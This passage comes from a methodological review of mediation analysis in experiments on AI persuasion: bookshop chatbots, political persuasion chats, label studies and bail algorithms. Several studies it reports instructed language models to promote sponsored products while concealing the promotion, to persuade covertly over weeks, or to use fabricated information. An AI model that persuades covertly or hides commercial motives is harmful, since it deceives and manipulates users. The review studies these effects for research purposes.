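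Each reply must also make sense in both versions of the page. If the promoting assistant writes "as the badge shows", its reply will confuse users who see no badge. The researcher has to instruct the assistant not to mention the page, which makes it slightly different from the promoting assistant the shop would use.

The experiment varies delivery separately from the reply as a whole, so content and framing still vary together. Separating them would require a third component, and testing every combination would require eight arms. A model could restate the promoting assistant's claims in the neutral assistant's tone, and vice versa. But the rewriting would have to leave the claims unchanged, so someone would still have to decide whether a phrase such as "the best thriller of the year" is a claim.

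### What random sampling changes

The neutral assistant could give the same user different replies, because a language model usually generates text partly at random. M(0) is one draw from these possible replies.

Replacing the neutral reply the user would have received with a freshly drawn one does not change the averages, because the random draw is unrelated to the user once the prompt is fixed. The experiment in effect picks a reply at random from the possible replies to the user's own prompt, so the natural and interventional effects coincide.

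Randomness does matter for statements about individuals. Suppose that, for a certain prompt, the neutral assistant warns in 20% of runs and the promoting assistant in 80%. If the researcher draws the two replies independently, exactly one assistant warns in 68% of pairs. If both assistants use the same random number and warn whenever it falls below their own percentage, exactly one warns in 60% of pairs. The average choice in each arm is the same either way, but the share of users whose reply would have changed depends on how the researcher paired the draws.

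Researchers also have to show whichever reply they draw. If they reran the neutral assistant until it produced a reply without a warning, they would estimate the effect of never warning, which is a controlled direct effect.

### After the user writes back

The experiment no longer gives the natural effects once the user sends a second message, because it does not show what the same user would have written without the badge.

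In the two-turn example, 40% of the neutral assistant's users asked about a rival book. Suppose that adding the badge raised this to 50% with the same assistant. Then 45% of users with the badge would pick the promoted book, against 30% without it, so the badge's effect in this trial would be 15 points. The effect would be 14 points if users had kept the conversations they would have had without the badge.

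The 15-point figure is the right one for an owner who plans to combine the badge with the neutral assistant, because real users would also change their questions. It is not the effect of delivery with the conversation held fixed. The trial would make this visible, since the share of users who ask about the rival differs between two arms with the same assistant. Without such a trial, an analyst could not predict the results of the missing arms from the logs. Robins and colleagues show that this prediction is impossible when both components affect the same intermediate variable, and a user's next message may well depend on both the badge and the first reply.

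In the experiments in Tomaino (2026), *From People to Prompts*, a label changed users' messages in this way. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases and tried to change their view. Participants argued less with the supposed AI and were persuaded more. People in pilot studies had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed, so participants in the experiments may have seen little point in arguing with it.

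The researchers varied only the label, but users who argued less also gave the model different messages to answer, so its replies probably changed too. The experiment measures the label's total effect well, but it can't show how much of that effect would have remained if both groups had read the same replies. Randomizing the label also does not establish Tomaino's explanation that less arguing led to more persuasion, because that is a mediation claim.

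### When the mediator is a belief

A company cannot choose which of two beliefs a user will have. In 2013, Kosuke Imai, Dustin Tingley and Teppei Yamamoto proposed several experimental designs for mediators, such as beliefs, that researchers can influence but cannot generate in advance.

The parallel design randomly assigns participants to one of two experiments. The first randomizes only the treatment and records the mediator and the outcome. The second randomizes both the treatment and the mediator. Subtracting a controlled effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect only if the treatment and the mediator do not interact for any individual. Without that condition, the design gives only a range for the indirect effect. In the bookshop the two do interact, and the second experiment would show this, because the badge would add 10 points without a warning and 30 with one. But equal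 controlled effects would not prove that the condition holds, because interactions of opposite sign could cancel across individuals.

In the crossover design, each person takes part twice. A user might first use the assistant in the neutral setting, while the researcher records whether it gives a warning. The user would then return and use it in the promoting setting, where the researcher would make the assistant give or withhold the warning as it did the first time. The second visit gives Y(1, M(0)) for that person, provided nothing carries over from the first. That is doubtful if the user remembers the warning or has already bought a book. The experiment with two replies avoids this problem because the software runs in both settings but the user experiences only one.

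Both designs are harder to use with beliefs than with warnings. A researcher can insert a warning into a reply, but can only try to change a belief, for instance by showing an independent review. Some users will ignore the review, and it may affect others in ways unrelated to the belief. Imai and colleagues' 2013 paper includes versions in which the researcher only encourages a certain value of the mediator, but these provide less information.

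A more recent design uses a separate group of respondents to measure what people infer. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* studies how American survey respondents choose between imaginary candidates for mayor. Many local ballots do not show a candidate's party, so voters may guess it from the candidate's race. In one experiment, respondents choose between candidates whose race and party are both randomized. In another, separate respondents see profiles without a party and guess it but do not choose, because asking the same people to do both might affect their choices.

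The researchers found that race had a strong indirect effect through the party respondents assumed a candidate belonged to. This effect favoured nonwhite candidates among Democratic respondents and counted against them among Republicans. Political experience had only a small indirect effect but a large positive direct one. The researchers also compared each attribute's effect with party hidden and with party shown. The difference did not always match the indirect effect, because it also includes any interaction between the attribute and party.

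The same design could test what people infer from a label on AI advice. Readers who see "written by AI", for example, may assume that no expert has checked the text. One group would see the label with a statement that an expert had or had not checked the advice, then decide whether to follow it. A second group would see only the label and guess whether an expert had checked the advice. The analysis would still need the usual confounding and cross-world assumptions. A third group, which would see only the label and decide whether to follow the advice, would allow a partial test of those assumptions.

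### Different labels on the same text

The simplest experiments keep the text fixed and change only the label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as paying college athletes or importing drugs. GPT-4o wrote one message for each policy, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about its author.

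Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of only 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). The comparison with no label is more relevant to most proposed laws, which would require labels only on AI text.

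These are controlled direct effects of a label, with the message held fixed. The messages here were already written, so the label could not change them, whereas the "Sponsored" label in the book experiment could affect what the assistant wrote. The result is therefore good evidence that this kind of label had at most a small effect on support. It is less useful for calculating delivery's share of persuasion, because everyone read a message. The 9.74 points are therefore a before-and-after change, and some of it may come from asking the question twice.

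Most participants believed their label. In the AI-label group, 94.6% thought an AI had written the message, while 89.3% of the human-label group thought a human had. Excluding people who did not believe their label widened the gap between the two labels to 1.82 points, which was still not significant at the usual level. This exclusion removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable, and the full sample gives the more reliable answer.

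*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a probability sample of 3,861 British adults, who read an article about universal basic income on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy hardly changed (−0.022 on a five-point scale, p = 0.62).

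A label can therefore change what people think of a text without noticeably changing what they think of its subject. Researchers who measured only perceived accuracy might have concluded that labels weaken persuasion. The label's position may also matter, because readers saw it after finishing the article, when it could no longer make them read more sceptically.

The experiment also varied two other components. Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, which weakened the label's negative effect on perceived accuracy by 0.160 points. This implies a reduction in perceived accuracy of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI writing seem more normal. The article came in two versions, one giving only the benefits of basic income and the other also giving the costs. They call this framing,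 but leaving out the costs also changes the content, so the experiment crossed content with delivery. The label lowered perceived accuracy by about the same amount in both versions.

Other outcomes can move in the opposite direction. According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people who thought a message came from AI were more open to an opposing view and felt less animosity towards the other side. The sign of an AI label's effect therefore depends on whether researchers ask about accuracy, openness or support.

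Gallegos et al. and Wang et al. both collected the data for their label experiments in mid-2024, when many British adults had heard little about generative AI. People who now use chatbots every day may respond differently to the labels.

### Changing the style as well as the label

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* and *Trustworthy FinAInce* (both Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) vary the framing and delivery of financial advice while trying to keep its content fixed. Both papers describe 285 American adults, the same eight scenarios and the same three labelling conditions, so they appear to analyse one experiment and should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

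For each scenario, the researchers prepared three versions of the advice, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community. The AI version was neutral and analytical, the planner's was structured around principles, and the community's was informal and based on experience. All three kept the same facts, numbers, core reasoning and recommendation. Participants saw the advice with the matching label, no label or a wrong label.

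Participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. Without labels, they still rated it higher on eight measures, by up to 0.60. The preference therefore did not depend on being told who wrote the advice. Correct labels added little to what readers could tell from the style.

Wrong labels made more difference to the AI-style advice, whose ratings for overall quality and fit to the situation each rose by 0.42 standard deviations when the label named another source. This looks like an interaction between framing and delivery, but the evidence is mixed. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* emphasizes that style and label shape judgments jointly, while *Trustworthy FinAInce*, which combines the ratings differently, finds that their effects are largely additive. The experiment is too small to settle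 this, with fewer than 100 people in two of the three labelling groups.

The styles also differ in more than framing. A community member who reports having tried a strategy makes a claim that the planner does not, even if both recommend the same thing. Each style combines voice, tone, structure and a way of reasoning, so the results cannot show which of these features readers preferred.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* also reports that a model including participants' judgments of the advice explained 82.9% of the variation in whether they would rely on it. Style, label and type of decision explained only 9.8% to 14.8% of the variation in the three final ratings. The larger figure does not measure the share of an effect that passed through those judgments, because the experiment did not randomize them. The same people also gave all the ratings within minutes, and anyone who liked a piece of advice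 probably rated it highly on everything. Participants had no money at stake.

### Recommendations that change the cost of a mistake

Institutions sometimes separate the components of advice without planning an experiment. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studies American bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 40%, a relative increase that would raise a rate of 30% to 42%.

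An algorithm's recommendation usually comes with a prediction, such as the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. Albright finds that the recommendation has an effect of its own. The results are consistent with judges using it to protect their reputations, since a judge can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a violent crime.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model how this can happen without any change in belief. Let *c*₁ be the cost of jailing a defendant who would have behaved well, and *c*₂ the cost of releasing one who goes on to offend. A judge who wants to minimize the expected cost releases the defendant if the risk of an offence is no higher than

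*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

With costs of 1 and 3, the threshold is 25%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends release, and a judge who wrongly jails someone against that advice bears an extra cost *d*. The threshold becomes

(*c*₁ + *d*) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*)

If *d* is 1, the threshold is 2/5, or 40%. A judge who puts the risk at 30% after considering what the recommendation reveals about the defendant would jail the defendant without the extra cost but release them with it. If the recommendation is instead to jail, and wrongly releasing someone against it adds a cost of 1, the threshold falls to 1/5, or 20%.

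Reputational cover reduces the penalty for a mistake instead of adding a penalty for disobedience. But if a recommendation to release halved the penalty for a release that goes wrong, from 3 to 1.5, the threshold would be 1/2.5, which is also 40%. In this example, data on how many defendants the judges release could not distinguish the two explanations.

A recommendation is hard to classify as either content or delivery. It is content because it states what the judge should do, but McLaughlin and Spiess also treat it as a default that the judge has a disincentive to reject, and a default is part of delivery. If the mediator is the judge's belief about the defendant, the effect of this disincentive belongs to the direct effect, even though the disincentive comes from the words of the advice.

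An experiment could show the recommendation to every judge but enter it in the official record only in randomly chosen cases. This would separate the recommendation's two functions, informing the judge and protecting the judge from blame. The judge would have the same information either way, but a recommendation that nobody else could see would offer no protection. If lenient decisions were much more common when the recommendation was on record, the difference would come from the judge's incentives. The comparison would not fully isolate the effect of information, because a private recommendation could still act as a psychological default.

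In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the algorithm should recommend jail in fewer cases when judges are reluctant to overrule that recommendation. It may also help to make no recommendation when the prediction is uncertain, which loses some information but leaves judges free to use what they know. The model assumes that judges weigh costs consistently, so its value lies in showing that better predictions alone may not lead to better decisions.

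### Eight covert weeks and one open conversation

Even a large experiment can't separate the effects of content and delivery if its conditions differ in too many ways. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

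The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

It would be easy to conclude that persuasion works better when people know about it, but openness was only one of several differences:

- **Amount.** The open conversation was certain to cover the policy. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, which may have happened rarely for many users.
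- **Focus.** One conversation was about the policy, while the covert arguments came up in the course of other exchanges.
- **Timing.** The open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade than that of an argument in the first week.
- **Text.** A model that argues openly can state its case at length, while one that hides its purpose has to be more cautious.

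The tenfold difference therefore reflects content, framing, delivery and the number of arguments people encountered. The comparison between the covert and unmodified chatbots mixes fewer factors. If the two differed only in their hidden instructions, the whole shift of 0.034 came about through the conversations.

Velez and colleagues wanted to know whether survey experiments exaggerate the danger of persuasive chatbots, and their design suits that question. Chatbots cannot force people to argue about politics for an hour, so a realistic test has to let the topic arise naturally. Measuring the effect of openness alone would require a different trial, in which everyone discussed the policy with the same persuasive model and only some people were told its purpose beforehand. Even then, the warning might change how participants argued back, so only the first reply could be the same in both groups.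 Comparing a chat with a static message, as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) does, has a similar problem, because only the chat lets the reader respond.

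## How much of AI influence have mediation studies traced to content?

Most experiments on AI persuasion report only a total effect. A few also report how much of an effect was associated with some feature of the text, such as warnings, length or the number of factual claims. Their figures, such as 57%, 74% and 44%, were calculated in different ways, and none divides the effect of AI advice between its content and everything else, although they look like content shares.

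### Open and concealed selling

The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues includes the most detailed mediation analysis of AI advice. Besides the arms described earlier, it had one in which the model had to persuade users without their noticing.

| Arm | Month (2026) | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | January | 22.4% |
| Chat with neutral descriptions | January | 26.8% |
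| Chat with open persuasion | January | 61.2% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and "Sponsored" labels | February | 55.5% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | February | 40.7% |

"Open" means only that the model did not have to be subtle. It was still instructed never to disclose that it was promoting anything.

The mediation analysis covers the 1,207 conversations in the three persuasion arms and focuses on the 20.5-point gap between open and concealed persuasion. Three language models coded every book description for eleven sales strategies, and a strategy counted only if all three found it. The researchers then scored how one-sidedly each assistant used each strategy. For example, an assistant that warned against three of the four ordinary books and against no sponsored book would score 75 points for warnings.

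Next came a regression of the user's choice on all eleven scores. Completely one-sided warnings went with 20.9 more sponsored picks per hundred users than even-handed treatment did. Multiplying each coefficient by the change in the score between the arms gives that strategy's contribution to the gap. For the three strategies with significant coefficients, the published figures give roughly these results:

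| Strategy | Score, open | Score, concealed | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat descriptions of ordinary books | 42 | 8 | 18.9 | 6.4 points |
| Personalized praise of sponsored books | 65 | 33 | 11.8 | 3.8 points |
| Warnings against ordinary books | 55 | 38 | 20.9 | 3.6 points |

Warnings have the largest coefficient, but flat descriptions contribute more because the instruction to be subtle changed them more. Including the other eight strategies lowers the total slightly to 11.8 points, or 57% of the gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 103%.

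A second analysis replaced the strategies with linguistic measures, such as word count and how confident the language sounded, and these absorbed 74% of the gap (78% in a supplementary table). Most of this came from length. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than the others under open persuasion but only 29 words longer under concealed persuasion. The shares absorbed by the strategies and by the linguistic measures overlap, since a flat description is usually short. With both sets of measures in the regression, only 1.7 points of the gap remained, so together they absorbed over 90%.

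### What the 57% measures

Users could not see the hidden instructions, so by the full-transcript argument the whole gap should have passed through the conversation. The 57% therefore estimates how much of the gap the eleven codes captured. The rise to over 90% is what one would expect from adding more measures of the same text. It is reassuring about the coding, but it cannot show that content matters more than delivery, because the design gave delivery almost no way to affect the gap.

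That argument requires the two groups of users to be alike, but the open and concealed arms ran in different months, in separate studies. Random assignment within each study doesn't rule out differences between the two samples, or between the models' behaviour in the two months. The labelled arm was the only persuasion arm that ran alongside the concealed one. Its rate was 14.8 points higher, but it also differed from the concealed arm in the warning and the labels.

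Confounding within the conversations is a more serious problem for the 57%, and Salvi and colleagues concede they cannot rule it out. Random sponsorship rules out the simplest version, in which some users arrive already wanting the promoted product. But the sponsored book would sometimes be the best match for a request by chance. The model could then easily explain why the other four were less suitable, and the user would probably have picked the sponsored book anyway. The regression would count those picks as effects of the warnings.

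The analysis also provides little evidence about the much larger effect of telling the model to persuade at all, the 34.4 points between neutral and open persuasion. The regression did not include the neutral arm. Under open persuasion, almost every sponsored book received superlatives and almost no other book did. With so little variation, the regression cannot show what effect superlatives had, and their coefficient is not significant. Yet superlatives were the largest coded difference in how the persuading models treated sponsored and other books. Applying the 57% to the 34-point effect would therefore require an assumption about the effect of the most common strategy.

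The eleven strategies also don't separate content from framing. A warning can be content, framing or both, and a flat description both omits reasons to read a book and sounds dull. Word count is neither content nor framing, though it tends to rise with both. A reader would have to recode the conversations, separating claims from tone, to estimate from these data how much of the influence came from content.

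### The label and its wide interval

For the label contrast, the estimated indirect effect through the strategies is small, at +0.6 points, and in the opposite direction to the 5.7-point fall in sponsored picks. The researchers conclude that the label did not change the model's behaviour. The interval, from −4.4 to 5.6 points, is too wide to establish this by itself, because it includes effects about as large as the whole contrast.

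The coded strategies are better evidence, since their frequencies hardly differed between the two arms. If the text hardly changed, any effect of the disclosure came mainly from delivery. The total effect is then a fair estimate of the effect through delivery, though the gap between January and February could bias it.

It is less certain why the disclosure did so little. Salvi and colleagues scored users on how accurately they could name the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9% under open persuasion and only 35.1% with the labels on screen. The researchers suggest that users saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. That is plausible, but the survey asked about bias in the recommendations, and users who had noticed the labels might still have thought the recommendations were fair.

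### Conversations against static messages

Comparing formats comes closer to varying delivery than coding transcripts does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, who rated political statements from 0 to 100. Most then had a conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 language models that argued for a set position. In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a persuasive message of about 200 words written by the same model.

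Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points, or 41%, more than its static messages did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10, so the static messages had roughly 70% of the conversations' effect for GPT-4o and two thirds for GPT-4.5.

Because the researchers assigned the format at random, these comparisons estimate the total effect of replacing a page with a conversation without any assumption about mediators. They do not isolate the effect of delivery, because they do not hold the content fixed. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, which left room for more claims than a 200-word message, and the model could answer the user's own objections. The remaining 30% or so could come from any of these differences.

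A useful third arm would show each participant the finished transcript of someone else's conversation, which would keep the text but remove the chance to reply. This arm would be imperfect because the replies in the transcript would address another person's objections.

### Claim counts and the 44%

The same paper gives the figure most likely to be mistaken for a content share. The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts at random. In the information prompt, they told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. In others, they recommended storytelling or appeals to the user's moral values, and in a basic prompt they just told it to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 points, the basic prompt by 8.34, and the moral values prompt by less than the basic one.

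GPT-4o then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). In an analysis of all randomized conditions, claim counts explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among models that their developers had trained for release.

The 44% comes from a two-stage calculation. First, a machine-learning model predicts the average number of claims in each condition from the language model, its training, the prompt and whether it had personal information about the user. A regression then uses that prediction to explain participants' final opinions. The researchers compared this regression's fit with that of two others, one without claim counts and one that also includes the best available prediction of each condition's effect. Adding claim counts closes 44% of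 the gap in fit between those two.

This is a share of the differences between persuasive conditions, whereas a mediated share would be a share of the effect of persuasion itself. Suppose three prompts produce 5, 10 and 15 claims and move opinions by 9, 10 and 11 points. Claim counts then explain 100% of the variation between prompts. But a line through these results predicts that a conversation with no claims would still move opinions by 8 points, so even with the third prompt, claims would account for only 3 of the 11 points.

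The real figures have a similar pattern. Claims could explain little of an average conversation's effect but most of the extra effect in the most persuasive conditions. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved opinions by 9.4 points. If each claim really added 0.30 points, the claims would account for about 1.7 of those points, or 18%. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims and moved opinions by 15.9 points. The 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5.0 of the 6.5 extra points, or 76%.

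This calculation is rough because it extends a straight line to conversations with no claims, which few persuasive models produce. If the first few claims matter more than later ones, the 18% is too low.

### What treating prompts as instruments would require

The researchers point out that they assigned prompts at random, so the differences in claim counts that the prompts cause do not come from the user. This resembles an instrumental variable method, which estimates the effect of something that nobody randomized by using a randomized factor that changes it. If the information prompt adds ten claims and raises persuasion by 3 points, the estimate would be 0.3 points per claim.

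The prompts meet two of the method's conditions, because they were randomly assigned and clearly affected the number of claims. The method also needs an exclusion restriction, which means that a prompt may change opinions only by changing the number of claims. This is hard to believe of prompts that ask the model to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Even the information prompt affected accuracy as well, reducing the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% with one version of GPT-4o. A weaker condition would let prompts change opinions in other ways, as long as the strength of those effects was unrelated to the claim count. But a prompt that demands evidence probably also makes a reply longer and more confident.

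The paper's results suggest that claims are not the only way the AI persuaded people. The researchers also trained a reward model, a program that predicts which of several candidate replies will persuade best, and let it choose each reply. With openly available models, this added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 points of persuasion, or about 2 points per claim. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 15% of the improvement. Either each claim was far more persuasive in these conversations or, more plausibly, the reward model selected replies that were persuasive for other reasons.

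In another arm, the researchers tried to vary the truth of the claims by telling one large open model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 points, and persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which is not statistically significant. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasive training and does not itself persuade. But the manipulation hardly changed accuracy, so it could not have revealed much about the effect of false claims, which remains an open question for a regulator considering a ban on them.

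### Slower and shorter replies

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, intervened on the text more directly. They paired British adults with either an AI or a human persuader in a text chat about one of ten policies. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters.

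In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.7). Another group of participants talked to a constrained AI that had to write about as much as a debater and take about as long:

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Claims per conversation |
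|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 |

The constrained AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6), and did 4.2 points worse than the unconstrained AI.

The 4.2 points are the total effect of a constraint that changed the length and speed of replies together. Because the researchers randomized the constraint, the estimate needs no assumption about mediators, which makes it stronger causal evidence than any of the transcript analyses. But it doesn't separate the effect of length, which affects how many claims fit into a reply, from the effect of speed, which is part of delivery. A reader who waits a minute and a half for each message also has more time to think of objections, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention that long, rapid messages may have left people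 less opportunity to do so. Four arms, combining long or short replies with fast or slow ones, would have separated the two effects.

The coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points compared with a non-political chat, and the constrained AI matched them. The unconstrained AI's effect was therefore close to 14 points. The constraint removed about two thirds of the AI's claims, along with its speed, but only about 30% of its effect.

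### The regression on claims gives a stronger answer

The same paper also uses a regression to test whether claims account for the AI's lead. The regression predicts each participant's final opinion from the logarithm of the number of claims and whether the persuader was an AI or a human. At equal numbers of claims, AI and human persuaders differed by 0.9 points when the constrained AI was excluded from the data, and by 1.4 points in the opposite direction when it was included. Neither difference is statistically significant. The researchers consider these results consistent with claims accounting for much of the AI's advantage.

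This is the older method of comparing coefficients, which requires the assumption that nothing else affects both the number of claims and the final opinion. But participants could end a conversation after the second turn or continue for up to ten, and those who found the discussion interesting may have stayed longer, heard more claims and been easier to persuade.

Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims closely predicts average persuasion (R² = 0.89). Comparing group averages reduces the influence of individual users' interest. However, the groups also differ in length, speed and who was writing, so the close fit cannot show which of these differences mattered. In a model that included both claims and words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, which is evidence against length alone as the explanation.

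The number of claims explains less well why the constrained AI only tied with the coached debaters. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6, while the AI made about 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have won. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, or else the AI's slow, short replies made it less persuasive in some way that the claim count does not capture. This may be why the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders changes sign when the regression includes the constrained AI.

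Participants' ratings offer some support for the claim-count account. The constraint lowered ratings of the persuader's arguments and of how much participants had learned by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 or 7 points. The larger drop in ratings of arguments and learning suggests that the constraint mostly affected what the AI could tell people. But participants gave these ratings after they had either changed their minds or not, and people who were convinced are likely to remember the arguments as good.

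Even if the number of claims were shown to affect persuasion, that would not settle how much of the effect was due to content. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data cannot distinguish. Each claim may add a little, more claims may raise the chance of reaching the one that matters to a particular person, or a large number may simply make a case look strong. The first two are effects of what the claims state. In the third, the impression of quantity persuades people, and almost any claims could create it. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (R² of 0.75), so the benefit of more claims did not seem to depend on their being true.

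### Identical arguments in different tones

The cleanest evidence on framing comes from an experiment that held the arguments fixed. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 British participants to judge a flood-defence project in an invented city. Participants first read an expert recommendation to set aside a budget for risks, then talked to an assistant that gave everyone the same prepared counterarguments. The researchers varied only whether the assistant was warm, praising questions and using emojis, and whether it contextualized its points by explaining them through the user's job, studies or hobbies.

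The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or contextualization alone reduced its influence by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. With both added, the difference from the plain version was 3.6 points, which is not significant. Neither feature, alone or combined, detectably changed decisions. In every arm, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

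Framing therefore changed how much the same arguments moved people's confidence, although the experiment did not perfectly separate framing from content. Contextualized answers were about 21 words longer, and both features made the text easier to read. The experiment also had no arm without the counterarguments, so it can estimate what framing added or took away but cannot compare that with the effect of the content.

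The researchers also tested whether tone affected persuasion through trust, measuring both emotional trust (roughly, feeling comfortable with the assistant) and trust in its competence. The indirect effects of warmth and contextualization through trust were close to zero, while their direct effects were significant. Both kinds of trust predicted persuasion in the regression, but neither feature significantly changed them. Here, the direct effects mainly reflect framing that persuaded people without changing their measured trust.

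Participants reported their trust only after deciding, and siding with the assistant might itself have led them to rate it as more competent. Yazan and colleagues therefore do not treat trust as an established mechanism. The null result is still informative about these two features, which had little effect on trust, whatever its role. Trust could still matter in settings that do change it, for instance by naming a respected source.

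Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, found a similar null result after training users instead of changing the advice. Of 274 Americans, about half completed a short game in which they played a language model in training, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then met an AI that asked for a donation, asked for money without stating a purpose, or recommended a hotel. The game lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%, though the confidence interval runs from 4% to 65%.

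The game also raised participants' ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who resisted persuasion. The game had no significant effect on trust compared with the video, and neither variable mediated the effect. Fan and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires missed whatever the game had changed. A poor measure of a real mediator would produce the same result, just as miscoded warnings make a content effect look direct.

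Questionnaires can also make too many mechanisms look important. In a final study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI raised charity donations by 14.7 pence more per pound offered than professional canvassers did. Participants rated the AI higher on all 14 items chosen to distinguish seven mechanisms. The researchers note that a general feeling of having been convinced may have raised every rating, in which case the items cannot show which mechanism mattered.

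### Word count and browsing as mediators

The 32.6% that *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* attributes to word count is the only figure in this group with a formal causal mediation analysis of text written with current AI. However, it concerns the quality of documents, not anyone's choices. In the experiment, 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc. worked in pairs. Pairs in the treatment group had to discuss a plan aloud and then have Microsoft's Copilot draft it from the transcript, while the other pairs used Copilot as they liked.

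The estimate has three weaknesses. The treatment group worked in the afternoon and the control group in the morning, so time of day may explain part of the total effect. Among the treated pairs, 26.8% produced no document, compared with 4.1% of the control pairs. A language model graded the documents, and its scores rose strongly with length, so the indirect effect through word count may reflect the grader's bias toward long documents more than any loss of substance. The researchers acknowledge all three, and their sensitivity analyses differ on how much hidden confounding the result could withstand.

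*How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases?*, published in 2021, reports a field experiment on real purchases that randomized whether visitors to an online bookshop saw personalized recommendations. The recommendations raised the likelihood of buying by 12.4% and the value of the basket by 1.7%. Much of this passed through the consideration set, the books a visitor looked at seriously. Looking at more books accounted for a larger share than looking at each book more closely.

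This mediator is the customer's own behaviour, so the result describes how recommendations lead to purchases but doesn't separate the content of the recommendations from their presentation on the page. It also requires browsing and buying to be unconfounded, but visitors who arrive ready to buy probably do more of both. A chatbot that discusses only five books at a time might instead work by narrowing the set of books a customer considers.

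### The estimates side by side

The table lists the quantity that each study estimates and the assumption on which its interpretation depends most.

| Study and comparison | Result | What it estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues: open or concealed persuasion | Strategies absorb 57% of 20.5 points, linguistic measures 74%, both over 90% | How much of a text-based gap the coding captures | No feature of the conversation drives both strategy and choice; January and February samples are alike |
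| Salvi and colleagues: persuasion with or without a label | −5.7 points in total, +0.6 through strategies | Mainly an effect of delivery, if the text stayed the same | The same two assumptions |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*: conversation or static message | Conversation 41% and 52% more persuasive | Total effect of the format, including extra text | Random assignment |
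| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*: claim counts across conditions | 44% of variation explained | Fit between average claims and average persuasion | For a causal reading, conditions work only through the number of claims |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: unconstrained or constrained AI | 4.2 points lost; lead over coached debaters gone | Total effect of shorter and slower replies | Random assignment |
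| Hackenburg and colleagues: AI or human, adjusted for claims | No significant difference left | Direct effect of having an AI persuader at equal claim counts | Nothing else affects both claims and opinion |
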